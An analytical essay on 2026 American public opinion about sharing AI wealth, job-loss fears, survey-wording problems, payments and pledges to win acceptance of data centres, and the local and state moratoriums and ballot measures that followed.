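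In a small experiment, Verasight told 849 randomly chosen people that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies hand over half of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public", and told the other 841 that the senator was Sanders. Support was 69% in the first group and 64% in the second, a difference that chance could just about produce in groups of that size. The drop was larger among Republicans, from 59% to 48% (Verasight, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 2026). Without Sanders's name, 21% of people supported the transfer strongly and 48% only somewhat.

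Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* describes a separate national survey in which 65% said everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. The share was 75% among Democrats, 62% among Republicans and 57% among independents. Most groups' first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, while the youngest adults preferred public ownership, share transfers and spending on retraining. Just Capital announced these results in a newsletter that omitted the sample size and the full question, so they deserve less weight than Verasight's.

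Cash was much less popular when Blue Rose asked how the government should protect people from losing their jobs to AI. Fifty-four per cent gave priority to creating well-paid jobs and 17% to giving people money. The two results may be compatible, since people can want a share of a windfall and still think a cheque is a poor replacement for a job. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asked workers in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India how much guaranteed income it would take for them to give up their jobs. A fifth would not leave even for 120% of their salary. Jacobs works partly for Google DeepMind, which supported the study.

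Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Sanders that he also wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but could not support a 50% stake, Fortune (2026) reports. In a 2021 essay, he proposed that companies above a certain value contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026). If a company issued new shares to do this and the public never sold any, the public would own half the company after about 28 years. Altman and Sanders therefore differ mainly over how quickly the public would gain its stake and who would control the shares, since Altman's plan would send stock and cash directly to every adult.

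### How firm the support is

Verasight gave respondents no argument against the stock transfer and no "I'm not sure" option. Around a third chose that option on two other questions in the same survey, about AI companies' motives and about who should settle safety disputes. If a third had also been unsure about the transfer, and the rest had divided as before, support would have been about 46%.

Question format has a similar effect on other policies. Two weeks earlier, Verasight gave 1,000 different respondents a list of seven AI policies and asked them to tick all the ones they wanted from policymakers. The most popular, ticked by 39.9%, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay a dividend to all Americans, according to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026). Only 8.7% ticked "do nothing". A list like this underestimates support, because people may skip policies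 they would approve of if asked directly.

Blue Rose's questions come closer to a debate, since each set two positions against each other.

| Question | For sharing | Against | Unsure | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight: support or oppose moving half of AI companies' stock to a public fund | 69% | 31% | Not offered | 69% |
| Blue Rose: help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if it limits tech profits, or give companies incentives to innovate, even if jobs go | 58% | 20% | 22% | 74% |
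| Blue Rose: make tech companies pay for the jobs AI eliminates, or let them profit as much as the market allows | 55% | 24% | 21% | 70% |

Among people who took a side, support was about as high in Blue Rose's questions as in Verasight's, so a brief opposing argument did little to reduce it. But Blue Rose's wording favored its own side. It described the alternative as letting companies "profit while eliminating jobs", which no defender of the industry would say. In both questions, companies would also pay for the sharing, so respondents gave up nothing.

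Critics of Bernie Sanders's bill raise objections that neither pollster mentioned. They argue that seizing half of a company's stock would violate property rights, discourage investment and drive AI development abroad, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big AI companies*. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that if the public's wealth depended on AI companies' share prices, the government would have a reason to remove regulations on those companies.

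Savers would also pay. Someone with $30,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 has about $10,000 in seven technology companies. If the tax applied to all seven, the saver would lose about $5,000 and gain a claim on a public fund. Many savers would still come out ahead on paper, but voters who heard about the $5,000 loss first might answer differently. Verasight measured opinion only once, so the 69% can't show a trend, though The Next Web treats it as a sign that opinion has shifted.

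The most durable part of the support may be people's preference for who pays. When Blue Rose asked how the government should fund a programme for workers who lose their jobs to AI, 49% preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI and 27% a tax on people with more than $50 million. The AI tax had similar support among Harris voters (47%) and Trump voters (50%).

### Resentment of the rich or fear for jobs

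People might want to tax AI companies because they resent the people who run them. A columnist suggests in Talking Points Memo's *AI, ‘Populism’ and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* that hostility to AI is partly "anti-oligarchic" because people have heard that AI will change everything and can see that a handful of billionaires are making the decisions. A simpler explanation is that people think AI will take their jobs and would be just as hostile whoever built it. The columnist admits that a logical explanation of public opinion may not be the true one.

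In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging the use of AI. Seventy-eight per cent said replacing human workers, and the same share said giving themselves more power. More than 70% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats gave each answer. In open-ended answers collected for Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, job loss was a top concern in every party, and one woman predicted both mass layoffs and greater wealth for the already wealthy.

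In YouGov's poll, 74% of people who were very worried that AI would replace jobs their family depends on were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with 35% of those who were not worried at all, a gap of 39 points. Among people who thought shared gains unlikely, 69% were pessimistic. YouGov doesn't give the figure for people who thought them likely, but it works out to about 19%, based on the 64% of adults who thought shared gains unlikely and the 51% of all adults who were pessimistic (0.64 × 69% + 0.36 × 19% ≈ 51%). That makes a gap of roughly 50 points.

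Beliefs about who will gain from AI therefore separate optimists from pessimists better than worry about family members' jobs does. Sixty per cent of adults under 30 were at least somewhat worried about their family's jobs, the most of any age group, yet they were also the most likely to expect shared gains and the most optimistic about AI. But anyone who expects mass unemployment will also doubt that AI can benefit everyone, so the question about gains partly measures fear of job loss. In ABC News' October poll, however, young adults were more negative about AI than older adults.

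Much of that fear is for other people. In *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024), most American and German respondents saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Blue Rose found a similar difference in March, when 79% were concerned about job opportunities for young people and 56% about someone in their own family losing a job to AI within a year. Mentioning AI seems to have inflated even the 56%, because only 52% were concerned about a job loss in the family for any reason, which ought to include AI.

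Resentment also has a weakness as an explanation for pessimism about AI, because it divides voters far more than AI does. Blue Rose found that 64% of Americans think the country is "rigged for the elite", including 88% of Harris voters and 41% of Trump voters. That is a gap of 47 points, while Democrats and Republicans in YouGov's poll differed by only 13 points in their pessimism about AI. Many Republicans who think the system is fair must dislike AI for some other reason.

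Evidence from seven countries supports neither explanation in its simple form. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want it regulated, but neither occupation nor trust in technology companies made a significant difference. Support for regulation should have varied by occupation if it came from fear of losing one's own job, and should have been higher among people with low trust if it came from distrust of the companies. However, support was high almost everywhere, which leaves less room for differences to show, and people can want AI regulated without disliking it.

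Fear for jobs may also cause the resentment. Jacobs found that people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to see the political system as rigged. The link was strongest among those who valued their work more for its purpose, company or status than for its pay. The questions on this came mostly from the British part of the survey. Distrust of the system may instead lead people to expect the worst from AI. But if Jacobs is right, a dividend would address only part of the grievance.

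### Whether people want AI promoted, restrained or compensated for

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy on what politicians should do about AI and industrial robots. The survey ran in October and November 2024, before most of the growth in AI spending. In a randomly chosen group of 3,304 who answered without first reading any political argument, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

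The researchers then offered a choice of real petitions on Change.org. In this group, 12% were willing to sign a petition for promoting AI, 17% one for protecting workers from it, and 16% one for doing both, while the rest would sign none. Only about 3% of the whole sample went on to sign a petition on the website. Of those signatures, 52% were for doing both, 36% for protecting workers and 12% for promoting AI.

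Everyone else in the survey first read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictional politician. The pessimistic statement raised the share wanting intervention by 6.7 points, the balanced one raised it by 4 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Yet all three slightly increased support for redistribution, for education and for regulating or breaking up large technology companies, by similar amounts. The optimistic statement, which promised prosperity, may have increased support for redistribution because it made people think about who might miss out.

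The statements did not make people more politically active. The optimistic and balanced ones each lowered willingness to sign any petition by about 3 points, and the pessimistic one made no clear difference. The statements also did not change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

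Blue Rose has tested much less restrained messages. It combined experiments on more than 1,000 social-media videos made between January 2025 and March 2026, and found that populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. Its example video predicts that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and promises a guaranteed job, health care and housing, paid for by the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI. By comparison, a Goldman Sachs economist cited by The Next Web estimated that just over 9% of the labour force could lose their jobs over a decade. Because the video both raises fears about jobs and blames the rich, its success doesn't show which part persuaded people.

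### Experiments on who owns AI

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary people's beliefs about jobs and about ownership independently. *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution* (Okubo and Wagner, 2026) describes an experiment that varies only beliefs about jobs. It began in August 2026 as part of a Japanese survey of about 9,000 people. A random half read a published estimate of how many Japanese workers have jobs highly exposed to AI, and everyone then says whether the government should reduce income differences. The researchers plan to ask again in early 2027 to see whether any effect lasts.

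Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial with 1,500 participants. Each person watches one of three videos, on technology replacing workers, technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated economic theory. A random half later read that economists think AI may raise the returns on assets such as shares, patents and data centres, and that wealthier households own most of these assets. The June 2026 registration lists no results.

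The trial can show whether information about ownership makes people want higher taxes on wealth. With about 750 people in each half, it could reliably detect a difference of roughly 7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. But participants answer questions about jobs and AI regulation before they read about ownership, so the trial can't show whether learning who owns AI turns people against the technology.

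## Whether payments, promises or information change minds

Many opponents of data centres expect the gains to go to someone else, so a developer could try paying them. In June 2026 the University of Virginia surveyed more than 3,200 American adults, of whom 2,642 opposed a data centre in their local area or had no opinion. The researchers asked these non-supporters how large a one-time tax rebate a technology company would have to offer every local resident for them to say they supported the project. That amount is their willingness to accept a data centre.

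The median was $10,000, and 22% would accept only a payment above $1 million. The median rose with household income, from $10,000 for people with incomes below $75,000 to $25,000 for those between $75,000 and $150,000, and $50,000 for those above that.

The university estimates that paying $10,000 to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million, which implies 24,000 residents. Much of the money would go to children and to people who already support the project. Non-supporters made up about 83% of the sample. If half of them switched, support would rise about 41 points, from just over 17% to just under 59%.

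That sum is right only if the median covers all the non-supporters, including those who said no payment could win their support. The university left these people out of its chart, along with those who wanted more than $1 million, and did not say in its summary whether it also left them out of the median. If the $10,000 is the median only for the 78% of non-supporters who would accept $1 million or less, it would win over half of that group, or 39% of all non-supporters. Support would then reach about 50%, so the same $240 million would produce a tie instead of a comfortable majority.

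An unsigned analysis notebook, *Data Center Public Sentiment*, covers 2,523 responses, apparently an early batch from the same survey. Some people answered loosely. One entered a 1 followed by 308 zeros, which makes the average meaningless, and one strong opponent entered minus $1.

The notebook also allows a rough estimate of how many people would support a data centre for smaller payments. It counts supporters as wanting $0 and gives the median price for everyone, for people who answered $1 billion or less, and for people who answered $1 million or less. The last group has 2,172 people and a median of $1,000, so at least half of them, 1,086 people, would support a data centre for $1,000 or less. That is 44% of the 2,495 people with a recorded price. The other rows of the table use the same method.

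| Rebate per resident | Cost in a county of 24,000 people | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18% |
| $1,000 | $24 million | 44% |
| $2,500 | $60 million | 47% |
| $5,000 | $120 million | 50% |

On these figures, the first $1,000 would add 26 points of support and the next $4,000 only 6. Some of the early gain may be an error. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was used to simulate the survey for the notebook, and its output included a warning that people who would refuse any payment might enter $0. They would then look like the easiest people to persuade. About 15% of the sample had no opinion, and they may have asked for little because they had no objection to overcome.

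### Why a stated price can mislead

Unlike the Facebook study, the Virginia survey had no real choices behind it. Nobody was going to receive a rebate or a data centre, so respondents could name a high price without risking the loss of a deal. They also had to imagine the building's size, its distance from their home and its effect on their bills, so two people who named $10,000 may have had very different projects in mind.

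The university asked when people would be "willing to say that you support" the project. A person could take $10,000, say they support the project, and dislike the data centre as much as before. Stated support may be enough for a developer who needs a council vote, but it wouldn't mean the payment had changed anyone's mind.

Payment can reduce support. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports interviews with 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village under consideration for a nuclear waste repository. About 51% said they would accept it. When the researchers asked the same people to suppose that parliament would also pay every resident several thousand dollars a year, only 25% said they would. The economists argued that many had accepted the repository out of civic duty, and that the offer of money weakened this motive. The effect is probably weaker for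 data centres, because few Americans see hosting one as a duty, but the offer could still make people wonder what the company knows about the risks.

Paying $10,000 per resident is feasible for the largest projects. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, puts the cost of Amazon's new campus in Montgomery County, Missouri, at $10 billion. The county has about 11,000 residents, so paying each of them $10,000 would add roughly 1% to the cost.

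Some places already receive money on this scale, though not as cheques. According to NetChoice, Amazon has committed more than $15 million a year for 15 years to schools in Marysville, Ohio. That is nearly $9,000 in total for each of the city's roughly 26,000 residents. Loudoun County, Virginia, expects $1.3 billion in data-centre taxes in 2027, according to a think tank funded by the technology industry and cited in Henrico Citizen's *As Va. officials weigh data center pushback*. That is about $3,000 per resident in a single year, but lower tax rates and larger school budgets are much harder to notice than a rebate.

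Promises of jobs have lost some of their appeal in Virginia. The share of the state's voters who favoured tax breaks for data centres that create at least 1,000 jobs fell from 61% in 2023 to 37% by 2026, according to Washington Post-Schar School polling reported by The Spokesman-Review.

### Attaching conditions

Residents tend to say that protection from harm matters more to them than gains. In a survey by Zencity, a company that measures public sentiment, 86% of respondents said the effect on local water supply was important to whether they would support a data centre, and 85% said the same of electricity costs. Fewer said so of jobs (65%) or tax revenue (61%), according to Route Fifty's *Water, electricity remain major data center concerns, survey says* (2026).

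Several organisations have tested whether a condition or a message can overcome these worries, and most have an interest in the result. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for rules on AI. Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, commissioned Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026). The Rainey Center, a policy group, published *Data Centers* (2026) with advice on how to win voters over, and Narrative Strategies, a communications firm, produced *Nexus Pulse March 2026* (2026). Sagatelova and Becker work for Third Way, which wants the country to build more data centres on terms that communities accept.

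| Source | What the poll offered | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Safety rules for AI | 21% allow, 57% keep out | 47% allow, 38% keep out |
| Global Strategy Group | Clean energy instead of fossil fuels | 35% support, 44% oppose | Support leads by 31 points |
| Sagatelova and Becker | No water use, no power costs passed to households | No comparison | 43% support, 41% oppose |
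| Narrative Strategies | Local hiring | No comparison | 65% more supportive |
| Rainey Center | A message about recycling water | No comparison | 37% more supportive, 6% less |

Organisations that campaign for a condition on data centres found that it was very effective at winning support. Third Way's result was less favourable to its own cause. Voters divided almost evenly over data centres in their state even after its poll removed two of the most common objections, water use and electricity costs.

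The AI Policy Institute describes its result as "majority support" for a data centre with safety rules, but the figure is 47%. It also reports that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept one. Those shares can't come from the question in the table, because fewer than half of all voters said yes to it. They almost certainly come from another question, in which 74% preferred a data centre with safety rules and 6% preferred one without. People who want no data centre at all could still have chosen the regulated one in that question.

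In Climate Power's poll, the share of voters expecting a data centre to have a positive effect or none on their utility bills rose from 35% to 53% when it was described as running on clean energy, although nobody had promised them lower bills. Voters may think that wind and solar power are cheap, or they may have liked the project more overall and so rated every part of it more favourably. If the second explanation is right, a developer who fixed one problem might get credit on others, at least until residents saw their bills.

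Narrative Strategies found almost no difference between the investments it tested. Local hiring and infrastructure funding each made 65% of voters more supportive, help with electricity costs 64%, and school funding and grid investment 61% each. These results are little help to a developer choosing between the investments, and may only show that people prefer a project with a benefit to one without.

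### What a gain of 31 points means

The Rainey Center surveyed 1,010 registered voters from an online panel in May 2026. It told them that modern data centres recycle water as car washes do, that many fill their cooling systems once and reuse the water for up to ten years, and that some newer ones need very little. Thirty-seven per cent said this made them more supportive and 6% said it made them less supportive, a difference the centre reports as a net shift of 31 points.

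This doesn't mean that support rose by 31 points. More than half the voters reported no change or weren't sure, and the 37% may include many people who already liked data centres. Earlier in the same survey, 29% had a favourable view of them. If all of those people chose "more supportive", only another 8% of voters would have done so, and few people would have changed sides.

Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that people who are asked how their opinion changed often report their current opinion instead. Supporters say "more supportive" and opponents say "less supportive", regardless of how the new information affected them. A survey experiment with a control group that never saw the message would avoid this problem.

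The Rainey Center asked one question twice, about AI in general. At the start, 57% of voters were more concerned about AI's risks than excited by its opportunities. After a series of questions about AI and jobs, including three rebuttals of the fear that AI will destroy jobs, the share was 59%. Because the repeated question wasn't about water, this doesn't prove that the water message failed, but the centre's claim that opposition "crumbles when voters get the facts" needs stronger evidence than voters' own reports of how their views changed.

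The centre's best-scoring argument, that new data centres bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid, is also open to challenge. Some do, but many buy power from the same markets as households, and a voter who hears that from a neighbour may trust the developer less than before. One campaign's poll suggests that some opinions hold after people hear counterarguments. Hart Research's *Recent statewide survey on proposal to end data center tax breaks* (2026), a memo that the campaign group Clean Virginia published, reports that most of 600 likely Virginia voters still wanted to end the tax breaks after hearing three arguments for keeping them.

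### An experiment with a control group

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a stronger test, run on 2,142 Americans in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned people to read a short text saying that AI reduces energy use and speeds up the move away from fossil fuels, a text saying that AI's energy use rivals that of whole countries, or no text. They also varied whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. Participants answered on scales that mostly ran from −100 to 100. The table gives the change compared with people who read no text.

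| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (could be chance) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies | −4.2 (could be chance) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Plans to use AI in future | −0.6 (could be chance) | −9.3 |

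A few sentences changed what people believed about AI and the environment. The average belief score was +8.5 without any text, about +29 after the positive text and about −21 after the negative one. But support for regulation moved only about a fifth as far. Even the 5.4-point effect is borderline, because the economists used a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. It would narrowly miss the standard threshold for statistical significance in the more usual two-sided test. Likewise, a message could convince people that data centres use less water but barely affect whether they would accept a data centre.

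The negative text also made people gloomier about AI's effect on humanity, while the positive one made them like smart thermostats and washing machines more, but didn't make them more hopeful about AI as a whole. This may be because the positive text was about the energy efficiency of buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general. If the pattern holds more widely, companies that advertise one benefit at a time will struggle to offset news stories about AI's total energy use.

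Brodeur and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. They did not test a technology company as the messenger, and Americans trust technology companies much less. In Global Strategy Group's poll, more people distrusted than trusted AI companies to look out for them when new data centres are built, by a margin of 27 points. For clean energy companies, trust exceeded distrust by 18 points. Third Way's focus group watched OpenAI's Sam Altman testify to Congress on the benefits of data centres, and most found him unpersuasive. One participant said, "He's the CEO of Chat, he's selling his own medicine."

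Participants in the experiment answered right after reading, when any effect should be largest. In the survey of Americans, Germans and Italians that tested politicians' statements about AI, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared two months later. The American sample also dates from 2025, when fewer people had a firm view. People who have since spent a year hearing about water and electricity bills may be harder to persuade.

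### The pledges to pay for power

In 2026 the companies made promises about the most common complaint. In January Microsoft said it would pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and would not ask for lower local property taxes. In February Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need and to cover price rises they cause for other customers. On 4 March several large developers signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge with the White House, committing to pay the full cost of the new power generation they need.

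The White House pledge is voluntary and has no legal enforcement. The Rainey Center found that 56% of voters supported it and 14% opposed it, but its question described the pledge as "requiring" companies to build their own power plants, which is stronger than what they signed. The question also named President Trump, which may be why 68% of his voters but only 48% of Harris voters supported it.

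Opinion of data centres has worsened since. Opposition to a local data centre rose by 12 points between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring and summer surveys. The share of adults who said data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs, the harm that the pledge was meant to prevent, also rose by 12 points between the two Pew surveys that Kennedy compares. The Rainey Center asked people to choose between making data centres easier to build at home and putting local concerns about electricity and water first, even if companies then build more of them overseas. The lead for local concerns grew from 10 points in February to 20 in May.

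These trends don't rule out an effect from the pledge, because opposition might have risen even faster without it. But any effect on national opinion must have been small. By mid-May only 9% of voters had heard that companies had signed. When the Rainey Center told voters about the pledge, the share who said it made them more supportive was 22 points larger than the share who said it made them less supportive. Even if those answers reflected a real change in support, and the same change occurred among all voters who had heard of the pledge, the national figure would have moved by only about 2 points (0.09 × 22), too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

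A better-known promise might do more. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports an October poll in which support for statewide moratoriums (temporary halts on building) softened when AI companies committed to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. But paying for power would leave other objections in place. In the Salata Institute's survey, expected quality of life mattered much more than electricity prices. People also have to believe the promise, and participants in Cole's comparison of four facilities rated data-centre developers as the most likely to break one. PJM's market monitor doubts that companies can keep the promise to pay for power under the current auction rules, even if they mean to.

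In the Rainey Center's poll, 61% of voters wanted Congress to turn the pledge into law, and 15% thought the voluntary version was enough. Two-thirds supported requiring a community benefits agreement, a contract that a developer signs before building and that commits it to things like local hiring and payments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* reviews ten agreements that developers have signed with local governments. Nobody has yet tested whether a government can enforce their terms on closing a data centre. The agreements also have no standard form of reporting, so residents cannot easily check whether a developer has kept its word.

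## How opinion reaches law, from local permits to Congress

People who doubt a developer's promises can ask a government to reject the project. In the United States they usually start with a town, city or county, because states leave most land-use decisions to local officials. Congress and the White House have far more power over AI, but a single issue may decide a council election more easily than a national one, which involves dozens.

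### Who can say no

A new data centre needs several approvals, and residents have some influence over each.

| Decision | Who makes it | How residents can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and land use | Town, city or county | Hearings, council elections, local referendums |
| Air and water permits | Mostly state environmental agencies | Written comments, pressure on the governor |
| Grid connection and electricity rates | Utility, grid operator and state regulator | Rate hearings and, in some states, elections for the regulator |
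| Tax breaks | Local government and state legislature | Elections and local referendums |

Where zoning rules allow data centres "by right", officials have to approve any plan that meets the written standards, so a hearing can change little. According to Tech Policy Press, Loudoun and Fairfax counties in Virginia and several counties in North Carolina and Michigan now require a special permit, which involves site assessments, noise studies and a public hearing. Officials can then refuse one project without banning the rest. Warrenton, Virginia, went further and removed data centres from its list of permitted uses.

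Utilities and state regulators decide what a large customer pays for its connection. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* describes "large-load tariffs", special rates that make big users of power pay for the grid expansion they require. Georgia's voters elect their utility regulators, and Democrats there campaigned successfully on data centres' demand for power, according to Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*

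Residents can also challenge the tax breaks. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted about two to one to require their approval before the city gives tax breaks to large developments. The vote came too late to affect the $15 billion data centre that OpenAI and Oracle are building there. Business groups had sued over the referendum, and a judge let it go ahead but warned that a court could invalidate the result, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026).

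Officials who approve an unpopular project can lose their jobs. In Festus, Missouri, four council members lost their seats after a dispute over a $6 billion data centre, Mathur and Sharma (2026) reported in *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* for the public broadcaster NPR.

A data centre can go ahead after a local government rejects it. Fortune (2026) reports that Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre and that construction began weeks later. Developers have started suing local governments that turn them down, and some have won, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. Some officials doubt they have the power to refuse. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice declined to pause data-centre applications after hearing legal concerns about their authority, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's newsletter,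 *The Rack Report* (2026). Other officials want the projects. Goochland County, Virginia, created a technology zone that settles approval in advance, so that individual projects avoid a fight over it.

### The ballot measures of 3 November

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres on midterm election day, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centres won 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorts the results for Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections.

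| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as on large data centres only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| New zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezoning, new permitted use or negotiating terms that would help a data centre | 6 | Defeated |
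| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Defeated, the industry's only win |

Some people's habit of voting "no" on any measure they don't understand can't explain these results, because opponents won both where they needed a "yes" (27 places) and where they needed a "no" (13).

Nine of the 41 measures were advisory, including all seven in Illinois. Ohio had 21 of the 41, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The places that voted were also not typical, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where residents have already organised or a project has caused a dispute. The results show that opponents win when they force a vote, but are weaker evidence about the thousands of places that held none. Still, an October poll by Bowling Green State University found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, so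 opinion in the Ohio towns that voted probably did not differ much from opinion statewide.

Voters decided six other local measures earlier in the year and favoured limits in all of them. However, only 26 states allow citizens to propose statewide laws or overturn existing ones by referendum, according to Deseret News (2026).

### How many places have limits

By August 2026, local governments had enacted more than 530 laws to ban or restrict data centres, according to a Heatmap count cited in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* The number of places with limits rose from 300 in late June to more than 500 in July, according to Tech Brew's *Data center states are banning data centers*.

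The National League of Cities, which represents local governments, found only 76 localities that had tried to adopt a moratorium or permanent ban on data centres, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Most of those attempts succeeded, and the league thought the true number was probably higher. Heatmap's count of 530 is much larger partly because it includes laws that restrict data centres without halting them, such as tighter zoning.

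In May, one tracker found that most local restrictions lasted six to 12 months and that only four places had permanent bans. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) describes local moratoriums as mostly pauses in which officials write standards. A town can adopt one without giving anything up. Mansfield, Massachusetts, passed a ban although no developer had shown interest in building there, according to Bisnow, a property news site. But DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted its moratorium while developers were proposing many large projects.

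### New York, Texas and Maine

New York was the first state to pause new large data centres. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that freezes state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Linklaters. The freeze lasts up to a year, during which the state is to write permanent rules. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation* reports that four hyperscale data centres were operating in the state and that developers had applied to build 39 more.

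The order is probably a case of opinion changing policy. Hochul had said that municipalities should decide the matter, but she was running for re-election, and in June both houses of the legislature had passed a broader one-year moratorium, by 44 to 16 and 102 to 39 (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). Her order gave opponents part of what they wanted. An environmental campaigner called it a halfway point between the technology industry and her constituents. On 2 December the legislature's version had not yet reached her desk (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

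New York, however, is a small market. New York and New Jersey together had 657 megawatts of data centres in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia.

Texas matters more to the industry. The state halted new grid connections for data centres until ERCOT, its grid operator, completes an audit, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, also ordered regulators to ensure that data centres were not raising Texans' bills, and promised to seek an end to a tax break worth more than $1 billion a year, PBS reports. But by April, companies had asked ERCOT to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large projects, nearly five times the state's record demand, and most of those projects will never exist. Officials might therefore have wanted to separate the real requests from the speculative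 ones even if voters had been content.

Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium in April, before New York's, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In November, voters in three Maine communities approved six-month moratoriums, and a fourth approved a partial ban.

Other states have added conditions instead of halting construction. Pennsylvania now requires developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and to get the local government's consent before the state issues permits. Arizona, Illinois and Ohio have frozen tax incentives. In early December, Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, backed tighter regulation while environmental justice groups pressed for a moratorium, according to *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026).

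When milder reforms fail, opponents sometimes ask for harsher ones. Data Center Working Group's *The Data Center Debate Coming to Your Statehouse*, an invitation to a campaigners' briefing, argues that this happened in Virginia and Georgia, where legislators repeatedly rejected bills on transparency, state oversight and protection for electricity customers. In October, Virginia lawmakers proposed moratoriums, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026). A halt in Virginia would affect far more construction than New York's. The campaigners also cite a Bloomberg count of nine governors or governors-elect who have promised or imposed pauses.

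### What opponents have stopped

News reports in 2026 put the value of projects that opponents had blocked or delayed at $68 billion, $130 billion or $156 billion. All three figures come from Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, and they cover different periods. Two other trackers, Relae and Heatmap Pro, count only projects that have been abandoned.

| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Size |
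|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | About two years to early 2025 | Blocked or delayed | | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
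| Heatmap Pro | All of 2025 | Cancelled | At least 25 | 4.7 gigawatts |

The $156 billion covers only projects whose value is public, and Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* gives $152 billion elsewhere on the same page. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) suggests that opposition held up projects worth almost as much in the first quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025, and about half as much in the second quarter. A few very large projects can cause such swings. According to Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update*, the second quarter of 2025 accounted for $98 billion, which leaves $58 billion for the other nine months of that year.

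Of the $64 billion in the earliest total, opponents had blocked $18 billion and delayed $46 billion, according to Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy. The delayed projects, nearly three-quarters of the total by value, could still go ahead. Adding the quarterly totals together could also count a project twice if opponents delayed it for six months.

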